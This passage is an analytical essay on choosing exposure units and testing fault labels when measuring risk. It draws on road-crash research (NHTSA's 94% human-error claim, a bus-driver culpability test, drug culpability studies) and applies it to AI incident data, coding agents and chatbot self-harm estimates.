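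Elvik proposes instead to count events that could turn into a crash, such as meeting an oncoming vehicle, braking, changing lanes or taking a bend. He roughly estimates that an average Norwegian driver has nearly 80,000 of these a year. He calculates that when traffic on a two-way road grows tenfold, meetings between oncoming vehicles grow a hundredfold. A Norwegian model predicts 12.6 times as many multi-vehicle crashes from the same growth, so risk per vehicle rises by about a quarter while risk per meeting falls by 87%. Elvik hypothesizes that drivers learn from frequent events and handle them better, but says that existing studies, which measure exposure by distance or traffic volume, don't properly test this.

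### Units for AI systems

AI has no standard unit of exposure like the mile in road travel, and the possible units differ in size far more than miles, trips and hours do. A single agent task may involve hundreds of model outputs, and one person may hold dozens of conversations in a week.

| Unit | Question it suits | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | How often does the model produce something harmful? | Many outputs never reach a person |
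| Message | Does risk change as a conversation goes on? | A few very long conversations can dominate |
| Conversation | How often does a request for help end badly? | Two messages and two thousand count the same |
| Weekly user | How many people might come to harm? | Light and heavy users count the same |
| Automated decision | How often does the system wrong an applicant? | Easy cases dilute the hard ones |
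| Agent task | What is the risk of handing over this job? | A five-minute job and a two-day job count the same |
| Agent-hour | How much supervision does a running agent need? | A faster agent does more in each hour |
| Action with lasting effects | How often does a payment, deletion or sent email go wrong? | Some harm comes from bad advice or from doing nothing |

Two hypothetical coding agents can swap rank just as the two groups of women did. In one month, agent A does many short jobs and agent B does a few long ones, most of which consist of reading and testing.

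| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 20 | 10 |
| Tasks | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent-hours | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Actions with lasting effects | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful events per 10,000 tasks | 2 | 10 |
| Harmful events per 10,000 agent-hours | 10 | 2.5 |
| Harmful events per 10,000 lasting actions | 4 | 5 |

Agent B is five times as dangerous per task but a quarter as dangerous per hour. The two agents are nearly equal per action with lasting effects. Such actions are the closest of the three units to Elvik's countable events, because most of an agent's reading and planning cannot delete a database. A manager choosing an agent for a particular job should still compare the two per task, using jobs of that kind.

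Harm need not rise in proportion to AI use either. Mengesha and colleagues note that models can get worse over long conversations, and that teenagers who died by suicide had often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. If risk builds up over a conversation, one conversation of a thousand messages is more dangerous than a hundred conversations of ten. Heavy users would then suffer more harm per message than light users, which is the opposite of the low-mileage bias.

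Medicine has the best institutions for counting harm, but even there the unit is unsettled. Santoro considers three denominators for clinical AI:

- **Every output of the model**, whether or not a clinician sees it. This suits the question of how reliable the software is, but one hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, and current records rarely allow anyone to trace a patient's injury to one of them.
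- **Every AI-assisted decision**, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. This shows how often care goes wrong when AI has had a say in it. Hospitals could count these decisions if their records flagged them, but most records don't.
- **Every patient encounter in which an AI system was active.** A hospital can estimate this most easily from existing data, and it shows how often patients come to harm where AI is in use. An encounter in which AI drove the diagnosis counts the same as one in which it did something trivial.

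Suppose a hospital uses AI during 1,000 patient stays, with 300,000 outputs and 2,000 assisted decisions, and six patients are harmed. The rate is 6 per 1,000 stays, 3 per 1,000 decisions or 0.02 per 1,000 outputs. If the vendor then sets its risk scores to refresh twice as often, the rate per output roughly halves without making any patient safer. A vendor who can choose the denominator can therefore easily improve the rate. Santoro adds that even a well-measured rate per decision can't show whether AI caused the harm, because patients are also harmed under unassisted care. He wants any clinical denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an acceptable average may hide a group that fares badly.

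Santoro quotes an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That figure measures how widespread the tools are, but calculating a discrimination rate requires the number of applications whose outcome the software influenced, which employers don't have to disclose.

### Writing the question down first

It is easy to choose a harm, find whatever usage figure is available and divide one by the other. Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent this by making the analyst write a *monitoring question* before looking for data. It has four parts, abbreviated to SORT, and follows a pattern that doctors use to frame clinical questions:

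- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period to count it in

The question then takes the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" The subject and the opportunity together define the denominator. In the team's self-harm question, the subjects are conversations between American users and chatbots, the opportunity is a request for support, the risk event is a harmful response and the timeframe is a calendar year. Someone worried mainly about teenagers would need a different question and different data.

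The analyst next estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, preferably from direct measurements by an authoritative source, or otherwise by combining partial sources. If neither is possible, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or the range spans more than two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), the analyst should abstain and report that the number is unknown. For example, a range of 50 to 20,000 victims is too wide to use.

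When the trends in exposure and harm per exposure are both clear, there are four possible verdicts. If exposure is rising, the situation is "escalating" when harm per exposure also rises and "mitigating" when it falls. If exposure is falling, the situation is "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when it also falls. Any other result is "unclassifiable".

### The self-harm estimate, step by step

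Mengesha and colleagues gave chatbots and self-harm the verdict "mitigating" because they estimated that relevant conversations tripled to 12 million in 2025, while harmful ones rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million. No source reports these numbers, so the team derived them from a few inputs.

They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They counted 18% of these as American, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots. This gave 34 million American users a week at the start and 243 million at the end. They then multiplied each week's users by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Finally, they multiplied by an estimated share of bad responses, based on OpenAI's tests of successive models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in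 August and September, and 8% from October.

The table repeats the calculation for single weeks. The July figure for users is an interpolation.

| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chatbot users per week | 34 million | about 160 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations (0.15% of users) | 51,000 | 240,000 | 365,000 |
| Assumed share of bad responses | 60% | 60% | 8% |
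| Harmful conversations per week | 31,000 | 144,000 | 29,000 |

With these inputs, the weekly number of harmful conversations fell by four-fifths in the second half of 2025 and ended slightly below its level two years earlier. The yearly totals show only a rise of two-thirds and miss the decline, which is the most interesting result. The team acknowledges that its method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

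The threefold growth in exposure comes entirely from growth in users, because the calculation applies the 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, to all 24 months. If later users were more or less likely than early users to discuss suicide with chatbots, exposure grew by a different multiple. The calculation also counts users per week rather than conversations, so someone who has five relevant conversations in a week counts once, and a conversation that continues into a second week counts twice.

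The harmful share, however, doesn't depend on the 0.15%, because that percentage multiplies both the harmful and the relevant conversations and cancels out. The fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from the assumed shares of bad responses and from how many people were using chatbots when each share applied. The assumed shares of bad responses come from a company's tests on what OpenAI calls "challenging" conversations about self-harm and suicide, and a model that fails 60% of hard cases probably fails far fewer ordinary ones. If only a tenth of real conversations are that hard, and the models fail a steady 2% of the rest, the harmful share falls from 7.8% to 5.1%. It still falls, but the improvement is smaller and there are far fewer harmful conversations in both years.

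OpenAI's tests also cover only its own models, while by late 2025 more than a third of the traffic went to other companies' chatbots. If 60% of those chatbots' responses had been bad throughout, the overall share for 2025 would have been about 43%, with more than 5 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million. The harmful share would still have fallen, because ChatGPT is so large.

The simulation that gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6% gave "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The team assigned each estimate an uncertainty factor, 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A factor of 2 means that the true number probably lies between half and twice the estimate. The simulation then drew many random values from these ranges and counted how often each verdict came up.

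The team's formulas give a verdict of "mitigating" in about 82% of random draws. The 58.6% is lower because a final step moves weight to "unclassifiable" whenever the direction of a trend is in doubt. The team also drew harm and exposure independently, even though it had calculated the harm figures from the exposure figures. An error in the number of users affects both and cancels out of the harmful share, so the simulation exaggerates the uncertainty in this respect. But the factors are rough guesses. If the factor for harm were 3 instead of 2, "mitigating" would drop to about 39% and "unclassifiable" would have the most weight, at 49%.

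There is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT's default model handled hard conversations better by the end of 2025. The estimate for all American chatbot conversations is much weaker, and the figures in millions are best read as illustrations. The AI Incident Database adds almost nothing to the case for improvement. Mengesha and colleagues' procedure for reading a trend from a database is to abstain when either period has fewer than three matching incidents, and 2024 had two.

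### Weak proxies and when to abstain

When nobody has measured exposure, analysts substitute a proxy that they hope rises and falls with it. A proxy that hardly changes is useless for this purpose. For example, the number of American adults who use the internet has been stable at about 249 million since 2023, so dividing the number of deepfake investment scams by it just reproduces the trend in scams.

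A proxy that grows too fast causes the opposite problem. To measure exposure to deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and star projects to bookmark them. They added up the stars for eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every two years. From February to September 2025, the AI Incident Database gained an average of 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period they identified. But after they adjusted for stars and media attention, the risk was close to its historical average. They leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky per use or the stars had grown faster than the incidents. Stars record programmers' interest in a tool, not how many videos each user makes with it, which could be one or ten thousand.

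The share of jurisdictions with face recognition is a poor proxy for how much police use it. Mengesha and colleagues relied on this proxy to study how often the technology leads American police to arrest the wrong person, because state and local forces don't systematically publish their searches. The last survey, in 2020, found the technology in 54 of 268 cities, and the team's central projection rises from 25% of jurisdictions in 2023 to 27% in 2024. Police searches on one commercial system doubled over about the same period, according to a news report the team cites. The proxy counts a police force once whether it runs ten searches a year or ten thousand. The team also had a handful of documented wrongful arrests a year and about 60,000 searches by federal agencies over several years, but it had no data on how many searches led to a wrongful arrest and declined to give a verdict.

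## Who assigns fault, and how to test the labels

When nobody has measured exposure, road researchers can sometimes estimate it from crashes. Drivers who are hit but not at fault are roughly a random sample of the drivers on the road, so researchers can infer from their crashes who was driving and how much. This works only if someone has correctly separated the drivers who contributed to their crashes from those who did not, and the people who assign fault usually do it for some other purpose.

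### Four meanings of fault

Suppose a car pulls out of a side road without giving way, and a bus hits it. The bus driver was within the speed limit and would have braked in time if they had not been looking in a mirror. Whether the bus driver was at fault depends on what question the person assigning fault is asked.

| Judgment | Question | Who usually makes it | What they have at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
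| Breach of a rule | Did someone break a traffic law? | Police and courts | A charge that will stand up |
| Liability to pay | Who owes whom, and how much? | Insurers and courts | The size of the bill |
| Causal contribution | Did this driver's behaviour help bring about the crash? | Researchers | A label that predicts crashes |
| Ability to prevent | Could this person or organisation have stopped it? | Operators and safety investigators | Training and discipline for an operator, future safety for an investigator |

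A police officer would probably blame only the car driver, whose insurer would pay most or all of the costs. A researcher would count both drivers as contributing, and the bus company might decide that its driver could have prevented the crash. Someone can also contribute to a crash without being able to prevent it, such as a driver who faints without warning. The maker of the bus did not contribute to this crash, but might have prevented it by fitting automatic brakes.

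Dorn and af Wåhlberg distinguish legal culpability, which depends mainly on whether a driver broke a traffic law, from behavioural culpability, which depends on whether the driver's actions contributed to the crash. They expect transport companies to avoid labelling their own drivers culpable, because blame raises legal costs. They also suspect that police and company officials seldom hold both drivers responsible. Insurance requirements, disciplinary procedures and the layout of report forms may encourage people to blame only one driver.

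Researchers also sometimes assign fault to a single party. When Teoh and colleagues coded crashes of automated vehicles, they asked whether the vehicle was the "primary contributor", so a vehicle that contributed a little counted the same as one that contributed nothing. Researchers have a stake in the result, too. Dorn and af Wåhlberg say their coding is meant to produce stronger statistical links between drivers' characteristics and crashes.

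### How "the last failure" became "94% human error"

Advocates of driverless cars have often said that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from a US government survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators went quickly to the scene, interviewed the people involved and assigned each crash a "critical reason". They attributed that reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in another 2%, with the rest unknown, according to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2018), a memo first issued in 2015.

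NHTSA defines a critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, and says it is often the last failure in a chain of events. Investigators normally assigned only one per crash. The agency warned in the memo that a critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor an assignment of fault.

Cases in NHTSA's earlier report to Congress, the *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), show the rule's effect. A woman in a pickup truck tried to overtake a minivan on a curving highway in the rain. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch (0.8 mm) of tread left. The truck spun, hit a barrier and then struck the minivan. NHTSA used this case to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, but recorded the critical reason as a driver error, "too fast for conditions". In another case, headlight glare made it hard for a driver to see an oncoming car. She turned left across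 its path, and NHTSA recorded the critical reason as her misjudgment of the gap.

A rule that picks the last failure will usually pick the driver, because the driver is usually the last person who could have acted. Investigators did not always choose the driver, though. When a woman drove past a stop sign completely covered by leaves and branches, they assigned the critical reason to the road, even though she was on an unfamiliar route and thinking about an appointment.

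Suppose investigators studied 100 crashes and listed every factor that was necessary for each crash to happen. They might find a driver's mistake in 95, a feature of the road in 40 and a fault in a vehicle in 15. These add up to 150 because many crashes have several causes. Fixing the roads could prevent up to 40 crashes, even though drivers made mistakes in nearly all of them. If the investigators had to choose one factor per crash, the numbers would add up to 100 and most of the road's contribution would disappear from the count.

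The survey can't supply the fuller list. Its investigators recorded other factors that were present, such as worn tyres or fatigue, but did not judge whether they had contributed. They also inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they would have missed many mechanical faults.

The warnings in the memo had little effect on how people used it. Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that the federal transport department and state agencies restated the finding as "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates major transport accidents, called the claim dangerous because it relieved everyone else of responsibility. NHTSA removed the claim from its materials within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t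 94 Percent’* (2022). A man who wanted Maine to abolish vehicle inspections attached the memo to his testimony as proof that only 2% of accidents were due to a vehicle's condition.

A weaker claim, that human error plays some part in nearly all crashes, has much better support. The US National Academies describe in-depth investigations that found human factors or errors in more than 95% of crashes. In *Crash causation and prevention*, Hauer (2020) accepts that such studies consistently find this, but calls it a "quasi-finding" that lends false respectability to safety policies aimed mainly at road users. In *Are crash causation studies the best way to understand system failures*, Lie and Tingvall (2024) go further and recommend dropping the word "causation". They worry that searching for a single cause draws attention away from roundabouts, median barriers and sensible speed limits, which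 protect people who make mistakes.

Neither version of the claim shows how many crashes driverless cars would prevent. Robohub's *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* (2014) points out that automation shifts some error from the driver to the designer.

### Testing labels on bus drivers

Dorn and af Wåhlberg propose a way to test a whole set of fault labels without reinvestigating any crash. If a driver's behaviour played no part in a crash, the crash was bad luck, and only more exposure can give one driver more bad luck than another. Among drivers with equal exposure, correct labels should therefore produce these patterns:

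- A driver's culpable and non-culpable crashes are unrelated.
- Inexperience, or anything else that predicts crashes, predicts culpable crashes best and non-culpable crashes not at all. Drivers whose only crashes were non-culpable therefore resemble drivers who never crashed.
- Drivers with many culpable crashes in one year tend to have many in the next, but non-culpable crashes show no such persistence.

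If officials wrongly excuse half of a reckless driver's crashes, that driver will have many crashes labeled at-fault and many labeled not-at-fault, and the first pattern will not hold.

Dorn and af Wåhlberg ran the test on records from a London bus company for 2006 to 2008. They included only the 2,277 full-time drivers who had worked all three years, so that everyone had driven for roughly the same time. Company officials had judged 44% of the crashes to be the bus driver's fault.

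| Check | Expected if labels are right | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a driver's at-fault and no-fault crashes | About 0 | 0.262 |
| Correlation of no-fault crashes from year to year | About 0 | 0.20 |
| Correlation of at-fault crashes from year to year | Well above 0 | 0.16 |
| Average experience of drivers with only no-fault crashes | About 9.2 years, like drivers with no crashes | 8.3 years, close to the 8.2 of at-fault drivers |

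The labels failed every comparison. The worst result was that drivers' records of no-fault crashes, which are supposed to be bad luck, were more consistent from year to year than their records of at-fault crashes. Dorn and af Wåhlberg conclude that the company had used a legal standard of fault and excused many crashes to which its drivers contributed.

The labels may not be the whole explanation, because equal hours don't guarantee equal exposure. The researchers acknowledge that some drivers may always work more dangerous routes. A driver on a crowded route in central London would have more crashes of both kinds every year, even if the company had labelled every crash correctly.

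The published averages and variances support this suspicion. If luck alone determined no-fault crashes, their variance across drivers would be about equal to their average. The average was 1.63 per driver and the variance 2.93, so these crashes were more concentrated among certain drivers than luck would explain. The concentration was weaker for at-fault crashes, which had an average of 1.29 and a variance of 2.01. To produce this pattern by excusing culpable crashes at random, officials would have had to excuse more than half of them. It's more likely that some routes were more dangerous than others, or that officials regularly excused particular kinds of crash, such as a car running into the back of a bus that had braked sharply.

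The same researchers had already compared two samples of bus drivers in *Culpable versus non-culpable traffic accidents* (af Wahlberg and Dorn, 2007). A harsh criterion, which classed 70% of accidents as culpable, passed the test because drivers with non-culpable accidents were more experienced, as the theory predicts. A lenient criterion, which classed 50% as culpable, failed. This fits the idea that most organisations excuse too much, but each criterion was applied to a different sample of drivers, so some other difference between the samples could explain the result.

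Based on these results, Dorn and af Wåhlberg recommend that at least 70% of crash involvements should normally count as culpable. They consider anything below 50% suspicious, because most crashes involve a mistake by at least one driver and a typical crash involves two drivers. That reasoning works for drivers in general but not necessarily for one fleet. If bus drivers are much more careful than the motorists around them, other people could cause most of their crashes. The researchers allow for such an exception. It would apply even more to driverless cars, which Teoh and colleagues found were rarely the primary contributor to a crash. A low share of culpable crashes is therefore not by itself evidence that an operator has been lenient.

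Their manual tells researchers to write down a criterion for culpability, code the crashes, run the checks and revise the criterion until the labels pass. They expect this to happen when about 75% of crashes are coded as culpable, and they accept a correlation below 0.1 between culpable and non-culpable crashes. A researcher who keeps revising may eventually find a criterion that passes by chance, so the final version needs testing on new crashes. A failed test is also hard to interpret, because either the labels or the theory could be wrong. Dorn and af Wåhlberg concede this, since nobody has an independent way to establish behavioural culpability.

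### When the operator writes the account

A language model can apply a written criterion to thousands of crashes, but if it is given only the operator's account, its labels may reflect the operator's point of view. Jang used the same model that judged reportability to classify whether the automated car had struck the other vehicle or been struck by it. Jang then compared the answers with a separate field in the same filings, which records where on each vehicle the contact occurred. The automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes according to the contact data, and the model identified 7 of them.

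Jang had tried to prevent this by instructing the model to judge by the geometry of the contact, never by fault, and not to consider who was careless or had right of way. Even so, the model labelled the automated car as the striker in only 4.1% of crashes, compared with 10.7% in the contact data. Jang attributes the gap to the model drifting towards the operators' framing. An operator might write that "the other car stopped abruptly and contact occurred", which is true but leaves the reader to work out which car hit the other.

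With only 26 crashes, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 48%, but even at 48% it would miss most such crashes. Its accuracy on the striking role was 87% across all the crashes Jang could check. But automated cars are seldom the striking vehicle, so a coder can miss most of the cases that count against the operator and still be right nearly all the time.

A car that strikes another vehicle is not always at fault, since the other vehicle may have just swerved into its path. Still, the missed cases would make an automated fleet look better in any analysis that used the model's labels, so Jang relied on the contact data to estimate how often automated cars are the striking vehicle. Teoh and colleagues also judged the primary contributor from operators' narratives. Comparing human coders' labels can reveal individual slips but not a slant in the text they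 all read. The contact data also come from the operators, but they have less room to frame events when filling in a point-of-impact field than when writing a paragraph.

### Responsibility in AI incident records

AI incident records contain several fields that a reader could mistake for findings of fault. The MIT AI Risk Repository includes a causal taxonomy that researchers also use to classify incidents. One field records whether the main cause was a human or an AI, and another whether the outcome was intentional or unintentional. Some events are easy to classify. When a criminal clones a voice to trick someone's parents, the cause is a human and the outcome is intentional.

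A crash in Indiana is much harder to classify. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked fire truck, killing a woman. The system failed to brake, the driver failed to intervene, and Tesla's designers had decided how closely to monitor drivers' attention. A coder who has to name one main cause faces the same problem as the investigators who assigned critical reasons. Adding up such labels to claim that humans cause some percentage of AI incidents would repeat the 94% mistake.

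The AI Incident Database also has fields for the developer, who produced all or part of the system, and the deployer, who is responsible for it in use. Editors use these fields to record roles, not to judge conduct, and "deployer" covers very different parties. When a Tesla crashes on Autopilot, the company counts as both developer and deployer, although a customer chose to switch the system on. In an attack with an AI tool, editors may enter an unknown hacker as the deployer.

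In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka used these fields to study who is held responsible for AI harms. They analysed 962 incidents in the database and could identify both the developer and the deployer in 71.5%. The two were the same organisation in almost 45%. Neither was known in 9.4%, and four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes.

Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to tag official responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues read all 163 reports with this tag and found that only five were official, proactive statements by a developer or deployer. None of the five gave enough technical detail for others to learn from the failure. Many of the remaining reports contained reactions from victims, campaigners or legislators, and some quoted a company that had answered a journalist or regulator. Those companies often blamed someone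 else. After a hospital found far more errors in a sepsis-prediction tool than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could tailor the tool to their own practice. When the publisher of *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-written articles under fake authors' names, it blamed the supplier of the articles.

Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party doesn't lead to more accountability. Incidents with a single organisation as developer and deployer make up 45% of the database but 33% of the 48 incidents with tagged responses. With only 48 incidents, that gap could easily be due to chance. Incidents with no known developer or deployer are clearly over-represented, at 29% of those with responses compared with 9.4% overall. But the tagged reports in these cases record other people's reactions, and tagging began only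 in 2023, just as deepfakes were becoming common. So the figures are better evidence of public alarm about deepfakes than of how identifiable companies behave.

The study's Tesla cases show how blame can shift from the driver to the product. Earlier research had found that people usually blame the human operator for crashes of partly automated vehicles, even when the operator had little control. Richards and colleagues noticed a different reaction when Teslas hit emergency vehicles. After a Tesla on Autopilot struck a parked police car in California, journalists noted that it was the third reported crash of this kind and asked why Tesla was allowed to sell the system. Three similar crashes with different drivers suggest a problem with the product, while one alone looks like driver inattention.

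The labels "misuse" and "user error" tend to hide the possibility that the system also contributed to an incident. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, describes misuse as a particular safety concern with partial driving automation, which does some of the driving but still requires the driver's full attention. A driver who reads a book at the wheel is breaking the rules, but the label doesn't settle whether the system contributed to the crash, or whether its maker could have prevented it by checking where the driver was looking. In discussions of AI, "misuse" also covers deliberate crime. If a database puts inattentive drivers and fraudsters in the same category, readers can't tell from the category whether an incident calls for better design or for law enforcement.

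### A proposal: the bus test for AI incidents

Nobody appears to have tested the fault labels on AI incidents the way Dorn and af Wåhlberg tested the labels on bus crashes. The test below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

The deployment would take the place of the driver. An AI company might provide a coding agent to several hundred businesses and log every harmful event, along with the number of tasks each business ran. Reviewers would decide whether the agent's behaviour contributed to each event. Non-culpable events might include a user typing the wrong account number or an outside service failing halfway through a task. Reviewers should not know which version of the agent was running, because they might judge a version with a bad reputation more harshly.

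The analyst would then calculate both kinds of event per task for each business and check whether the two were correlated. This takes many deployments. With 50, even perfectly good labels would produce a correlation stronger than 0.2, positive or negative, about one time in six by chance. Measuring the correlation to within 0.1 takes nearly 400 deployments. Events also have to be fairly common. The bus manual's minimum is an average of half a crash per driver.

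The assumption that other people's errors are spread evenly is weaker for AI than for buses, because London's bus drivers all share the roads with much the same public, while each business has its own staff. A business with careless staff will have more genuine user errors every month, however well the coders label incidents. Some businesses will also give the agent harder tasks, just as some bus drivers get worse routes.

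A version change avoids most of this difficulty because the same people keep doing the same work with a different agent. Ideally, the company would randomly assign the two versions during the same weeks.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Events labelled "system fault" | 60 | 30 |
| Events labelled "user error" | 80 | 50 |

If users alone had caused the 80 events labelled "user error", the number should have stayed roughly the same under the new version. It fell to 50, a drop that would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. The new version halved the acknowledged system faults. If it also halved the system faults mislabelled as "user error", the drop of 30 implies that the system caused 60 of the original 80 events.

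The fall might also have happened because the new version asks users to confirm an account number before sending money, and so catches mistakes that really were theirs. In that case the old version didn't contribute to those events, but a better design could have prevented them. The test doesn't distinguish events the product contributed to from events it only failed to prevent, so the company would still have to read the records of the kinds of events that stopped happening. In either case, it would have learned that it could reduce "user errors" by changing the product.

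Public databases can't currently support this test because they rarely include the number of tasks, and few deployments appear in them more than once or twice. The companies that hold the necessary logs could run it, but they also have the most to gain from the label "user error".

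## Culpability analysis: estimating risk from responsibility scores

If the fault labels on a set of crashes are sound, researchers can use them to estimate how much a drug, or any other factor, raises a driver's risk of causing a crash. They don't need to know how far anyone drove. This technique, called culpability analysis or responsibility analysis, rests on a simple idea: a drug that makes people drive badly should turn up more often in drivers who caused their crashes than in drivers whom somebody else hit. It has four steps:

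1. Collect crashes and find out which drivers had the factor, for example by testing their blood.
2. Score how responsible each driver was, without knowing who had the factor.
3. Use the scores to split the drivers into a culpable and a non-culpable group.
4. Compare how common the factor is in the two groups.

### Scoring responsibility

In 1994 Robertson and Drummer published a scoring system that many later studies adopted or adapted. The coder looks for circumstances that would excuse the driver, under eight headings: road condition, vehicle condition, driving conditions, type of accident, witness observations, obedience to road rules, difficulty of the driving task, and driver fatigue. The coder gives a heading 1 point if it offers no excuse and up to 3 or 4 if it offers a good one. Drivers with a total of 8 to 12 count as responsible, those with 13 to 15 as "contributory", and those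 with more than 15 as not responsible (Gil-Jardiné, Née and colleagues, 2017, *The distracted mind on the wheel*).

A driver who runs off a dry, straight road in a car in good condition, with no mitigating factor under any heading, scores 8. If ice, fog and an awkward junction each scored 3 points instead of 1, the total would be 14, which is classed as contributory. If a brake failure also scored 3 instead of 1, the total would be 16, and the driver would be classed as not culpable.

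Including fatigue in the score can hide a drug's effect. If a sedative makes a driver drowsy and the drowsiness earns points, the driver is rated less responsible because of the very effect the researcher is looking for. The French version avoids this problem because it leaves out fatigue. Police records in France lack information on fatigue and witness observations, so researchers there score the other six headings and multiply the total by 8/6. *Prescription Medicines and the Risk of Road Traffic Crashes* reports that scores from a French adaptation agreed fairly well with independent experts' judgments (kappa = 0.71).

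Contributory drivers are hard to classify because the method needs two groups, responsible and not responsible. *Cannabis and road crashes* (White, 2017) reviews seven culpability studies that tested drivers' blood for cannabis. Three left contributory drivers out, two counted them as responsible, one counted them as not responsible, and one divided them between the two groups. *Cannabis, alcohol and fatal road accidents* (Martin, Gadegbeku and colleagues, 2017) counts drivers who share responsibility as responsible, because the crash would not have happened without their mistake.

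Whether partly culpable drivers are counted as culpable or excluded can matter a great deal when few drivers have the risk factor. Rogeberg and Elvik (2016), in *The effects of cannabis intoxication on motor vehicle collision revisited and revised*, found that an earlier review had counted them as culpable in an American study but excluded them from an Australian one. Excluding them from the American study too cut its odds ratio from 4.4 to 1.7.

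### Why the odds ratio measures risk

Suppose drivers who have taken a drug cover N₁ miles and other drivers cover N₀ miles, both unknown. The drugged drivers cause c₁ crashes per mile and the others cause c₀. Each group also has u crashes per mile that are someone else's fault.

| | Culpable crashes | Non-culpable crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Drug present | c₁ × N₁ | u × N₁ |
| Drug absent | c₀ × N₀ | u × N₀ |

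Dividing the first column by the second in each row removes the unknown mileage:

**odds ratio = (c₁N₁ ÷ uN₁) ÷ (c₀N₀ ÷ uN₀) = c₁ ÷ c₀**

The odds ratio therefore equals the ratio of the two culpable-crash rates, provided that u is the same in both rows. This condition is the *random-sample assumption*: drivers get into crashes through other people's mistakes in proportion to how much they drive, so the non-culpable drivers are a random sample of those on the road.

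Here is the calculation with invented numbers.

| | Culpable | Non-culpable |
|---|---|---|
| Drug present | 60 | 20 |
| Drug absent | 200 | 200 |

The odds of being culpable are 3 with the drug and 1 without it, so the odds ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 5.2.

The random-sample assumption fails if the drug also makes drivers slower to avoid other people's mistakes. Suppose drivers on the drug therefore have 50% more non-culpable crashes per mile. Their 20 non-culpable crashes in the table then represent only as much driving as 13.3 such crashes among drug-free drivers, and the true ratio of culpable-crash rates is 4.5. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly confirm the assumption without data on drivers who didn't crash. They find some reassurance in their alcohol data, where 2.1% of non-responsible drivers tested positive, close to the 2.7%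 in a large survey of drivers in Belgium.

An odds ratio of 3 doesn't mean that drugged drivers crash three times as often. In the invented table they have a tenth as many non-culpable crashes as other drivers, so they do a tenth as much driving. They have 80 crashes altogether and the others have 400, which is a fifth as many. Their overall crash rate is therefore only twice as high. Rogeberg and Elvik give a formula for the conversion:

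**ratio of all crashes = odds ratio × culpable share + (1 − culpable share)**

The culpable share is the proportion of drug-free drivers who were culpable. Here it is one half, so the answer is 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

Researchers often report the culpability odds ratio as if it were the increase in total crash risk. Røgeberg (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the crash risk of cannabis-positive drivers in culpability studies*, calls this mistake "interpretational bias". Pooling 13 studies, he estimated that cannabis raised the risk of a culpable crash by 42% and the risk of any crash by 28%. Martin and colleagues object to adding non-responsible drivers back into the estimate because they want to find what causes crashes. Both figures are legitimate. A health service estimating how many crashes cannabis adds needs the 28% figure, while someone studying how cannabis affects driving needs the 42% figure.

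### Why coders should not know

Suppose the coder in the invented example knows who took the drug, and moves 5 of the 20 non-culpable drugged drivers into the culpable group. The odds become 65 to 15 and the odds ratio rises from 3 to 4.3, although the coder has relabeled only about 1% of the 480 drivers.

A coder who doesn't know which drivers took the drug can still make mistakes, but the error rate should be the same in both groups. If the coder wrongly blames a quarter of the non-culpable drivers in each group, the drugged drivers again split into 65 culpable and 15 non-culpable, but the others split into 250 and 150. The odds ratio falls to 2.6. Random errors like these usually make an effect look smaller, whereas errors that depend on the drug can make an effect appear where there is none.

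It is hard to keep coders from learning that a driver had been drinking. White points out that a police report may say the driver smelt of alcohol, and that even after someone deletes the remark, a description of the car weaving before the crash still suggests drinking. Martin and colleagues had experts work from detailed police files and told them to ignore intoxication. They checked that the experts had complied, but experts who know a driver was drunk need discipline to disregard it.

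Martin and colleagues' results also show that the scoring method can matter a lot. In their 2011 data, drivers over the alcohol limit had 17.8 times the odds of being responsible for a fatal crash. An earlier French study, which used a version of Robertson and Drummer's points, had put the figure at 8.5. When Martin and colleagues applied the earlier method to the newer crashes, the difference nearly vanished. The experts may have labelled crashes more accurately than the points system, so that fewer random errors diluted the effect, or the drivers' drunkenness may have influenced them after all. The check on the experts' compliance favours the first explanation. The two studies' cannabis estimates were much closer, at 1.65 and 1.78.

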